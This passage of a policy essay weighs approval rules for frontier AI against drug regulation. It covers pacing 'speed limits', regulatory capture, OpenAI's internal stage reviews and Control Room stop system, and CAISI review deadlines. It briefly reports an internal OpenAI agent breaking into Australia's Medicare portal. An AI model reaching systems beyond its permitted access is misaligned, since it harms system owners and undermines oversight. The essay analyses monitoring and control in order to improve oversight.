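Requiring approval also harms some patients. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had sharply cut the number of new drugs without bringing comparable benefits. Patients harmed by an approved drug can complain, but those who would have recovered with a delayed drug rarely know they have reason to. An agency that listens mainly to complaints may therefore be too cautious.

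AI models can also do harm before release. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI model, so a rule requiring approval for release would not have stopped it. An approval system for AI would also need some control over research, as drug law has over clinical trials.

### Amodei's plan

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and called for the government to block or reverse releases that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

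The law would apply before a model is released. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that companies would have to assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh says these rules together come close to a licence to train.

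However, a power to block can work with either default. A developer could be free to train until the agency objects, or have to wait until the agency has checked the developer's safeguards. A statute would need to specify whether the developer may train when the agency hasn't answered.

Under the speed limit described in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. This is like the 30-day rule for drug trials, because it gives an overseer time to find a reason to object. If nobody uses that time to test the model, the wait delays the danger without reducing it much.

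The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which could become longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost too inadequate for words. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

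Fourteen days is also short compared with how long problems can take to surface. OpenAI needed up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach in its own records. If a fault in a new model took as long to notice, Anthropic's wait would have ended almost six weeks before anyone found it, while a 60-day wait would just have covered it. Testers deliberately looking for faults should find many of them sooner. Amodei also presents the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step.

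### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that testing and paperwork are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

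A fixed review cost does burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose a review costs $10 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the review, while a company with $10 million would spend all of it. Waiting is also harder on small companies. A start-up with enough money for one year would spend about a quarter of it during a 90-day wait.

How far this counts against Amodei's plan depends on whom the plan covers. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, which would exempt most small custom models. But Khan notes that evaluations and audits could still act as a "tollbooth" when a start-up first reaches the frontier, depending on where the threshold lies and who pays. A public fund, as in Gujarat, would reduce that problem. Exempting companies by size alone would be riskier, because people can remove the safeguards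 from a powerful downloadable model.

Capture doesn't require an approval rule, either. OpenAI's June proposal gives the government no power to block a model, but Khan warns that developers would help design the tests and supply many of the measurements. Companies could then influence what counts as dangerous, even under a rule that looks light. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that preceded the plan, Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of capture before. Anthropic may well benefit from stricter rules, which is a good reason for somebody else to write the tests but doesn't show that the rules are wrong.

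### OpenAI's internal reviews

OpenAI already applies something like an approval rule to itself. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

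OpenAI has also built the stop button that Article 14 calls for in other systems. Its paper *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The total response time also depends on how quickly monitoring prompts that decision. If Control Room itself fails, the model's output stops. This design, which engineers call failing safe, keeps a failure in the oversight system from being mistaken for approval.

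OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. This would put the burden of proof on the team that wants to proceed. The company describes full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. Reviewers would still have to find any flaws in a long argument written by colleagues who know the model better than they do.

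These reviews have a clear advantage over government ones, since OpenAI's staff can see its models and logs directly. But they aren't independent, because the same company builds the model, reviews it and earns money from releasing it. An outsider who thinks a review went wrong has nobody to appeal to. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models in September, so it is willing to make some sacrifices, but it also decided when the pause should end.

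### Whether a government could object in time

In Control Room, OpenAI's research models stop when their overseer breaks down. OpenAI's June proposal for the government uses the opposite default. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate the most capable ones before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

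One argument for treating the two differently is that stopping a research job may delay work by a few hours, whereas a slow agency could hold back a useful product for months, and the developer could do nothing to speed it up. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim, but objects that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest.

| Arrangement | What happens if the overseer does nothing |
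|---|---|
| US drug trial | The trial may start after 30 days |
| US drug sale | The drug stays off the market |
| Amodei's proposed speed limit | The model can help build its successor after 60 to 90 days |
| OpenAI's June proposal | The developer can release the model after the deadline |
| OpenAI's Control Room | The job continues, but output stops if the system itself fails |

How much the default matters depends on how many models the agency can review in time. Suppose that its objections are binding, unlike CAISI's under OpenAI's proposal. Then the number of dangerous models released is:

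Under an objection rule = D × (1 − c × d)

Under an approval rule = D × c × (1 − d)

Here D is the number of dangerous models, c is the share of all models the agency reviews in time, and d is the share of dangerous models that a review catches. In a hypothetical year, developers finish 20 models, two of them dangerous. The agency reviews half of the 20 and catches 80% of the dangerous ones it reviews. An average of 1.2 dangerous models are released under an objection rule and 0.2 under an approval rule, but the approval rule also leaves nine safe models waiting. The approval rule is better if releasing one dangerous model is worse than delaying nine safe ones, which seems likely for a model that could help cause a catastrophe and unlikely for one that writes bad advertisements. If the agency could review everything in time, c would be 1 and an average of 0.4 dangerous models would be released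 under either rule.

More staff would therefore ease the conflict between the two rules. A draft House bill implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Khan. OpenAI has given a daily figure for its spending on reviewing its own agents' activity, which works out to over $180 million a year. The tasks differ, but CAISI would have to evaluate every leading developer's models with little more than half that sum. Khan thinks the harder problem is hiring experts, because AI companies pay them far more.

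Even a well-funded agency would lack some of the knowledge it needs. Khan points out that nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is improving itself, although both are central to OpenAI's proposal. A reviewer can't easily justify an objection without a standard to cite. A rule requiring approval would shift that problem to the developer, who would have to show that a model was safe without an agreed test and might wait indefinitely.

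Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI misses a deadline, instead of automatic permission. This is close to what Kelsey achieved by restarting the clock, except that the reviewer wouldn't have to find a fault in the application first. An extension combined with a power to block would suit most new models. The drug precedent supports requiring approval for the few whose failure nobody could reverse, as long as Congress pays for enough reviewers to keep the wait short.

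Congress has passed none of this. The leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, and VandeHei and Allen note that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI now supports government action on pacing but says its concrete proposals are still to come. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Parekh expects Senate Democrats to introduce a comprehensive AI bill, which would still need the president's signature.
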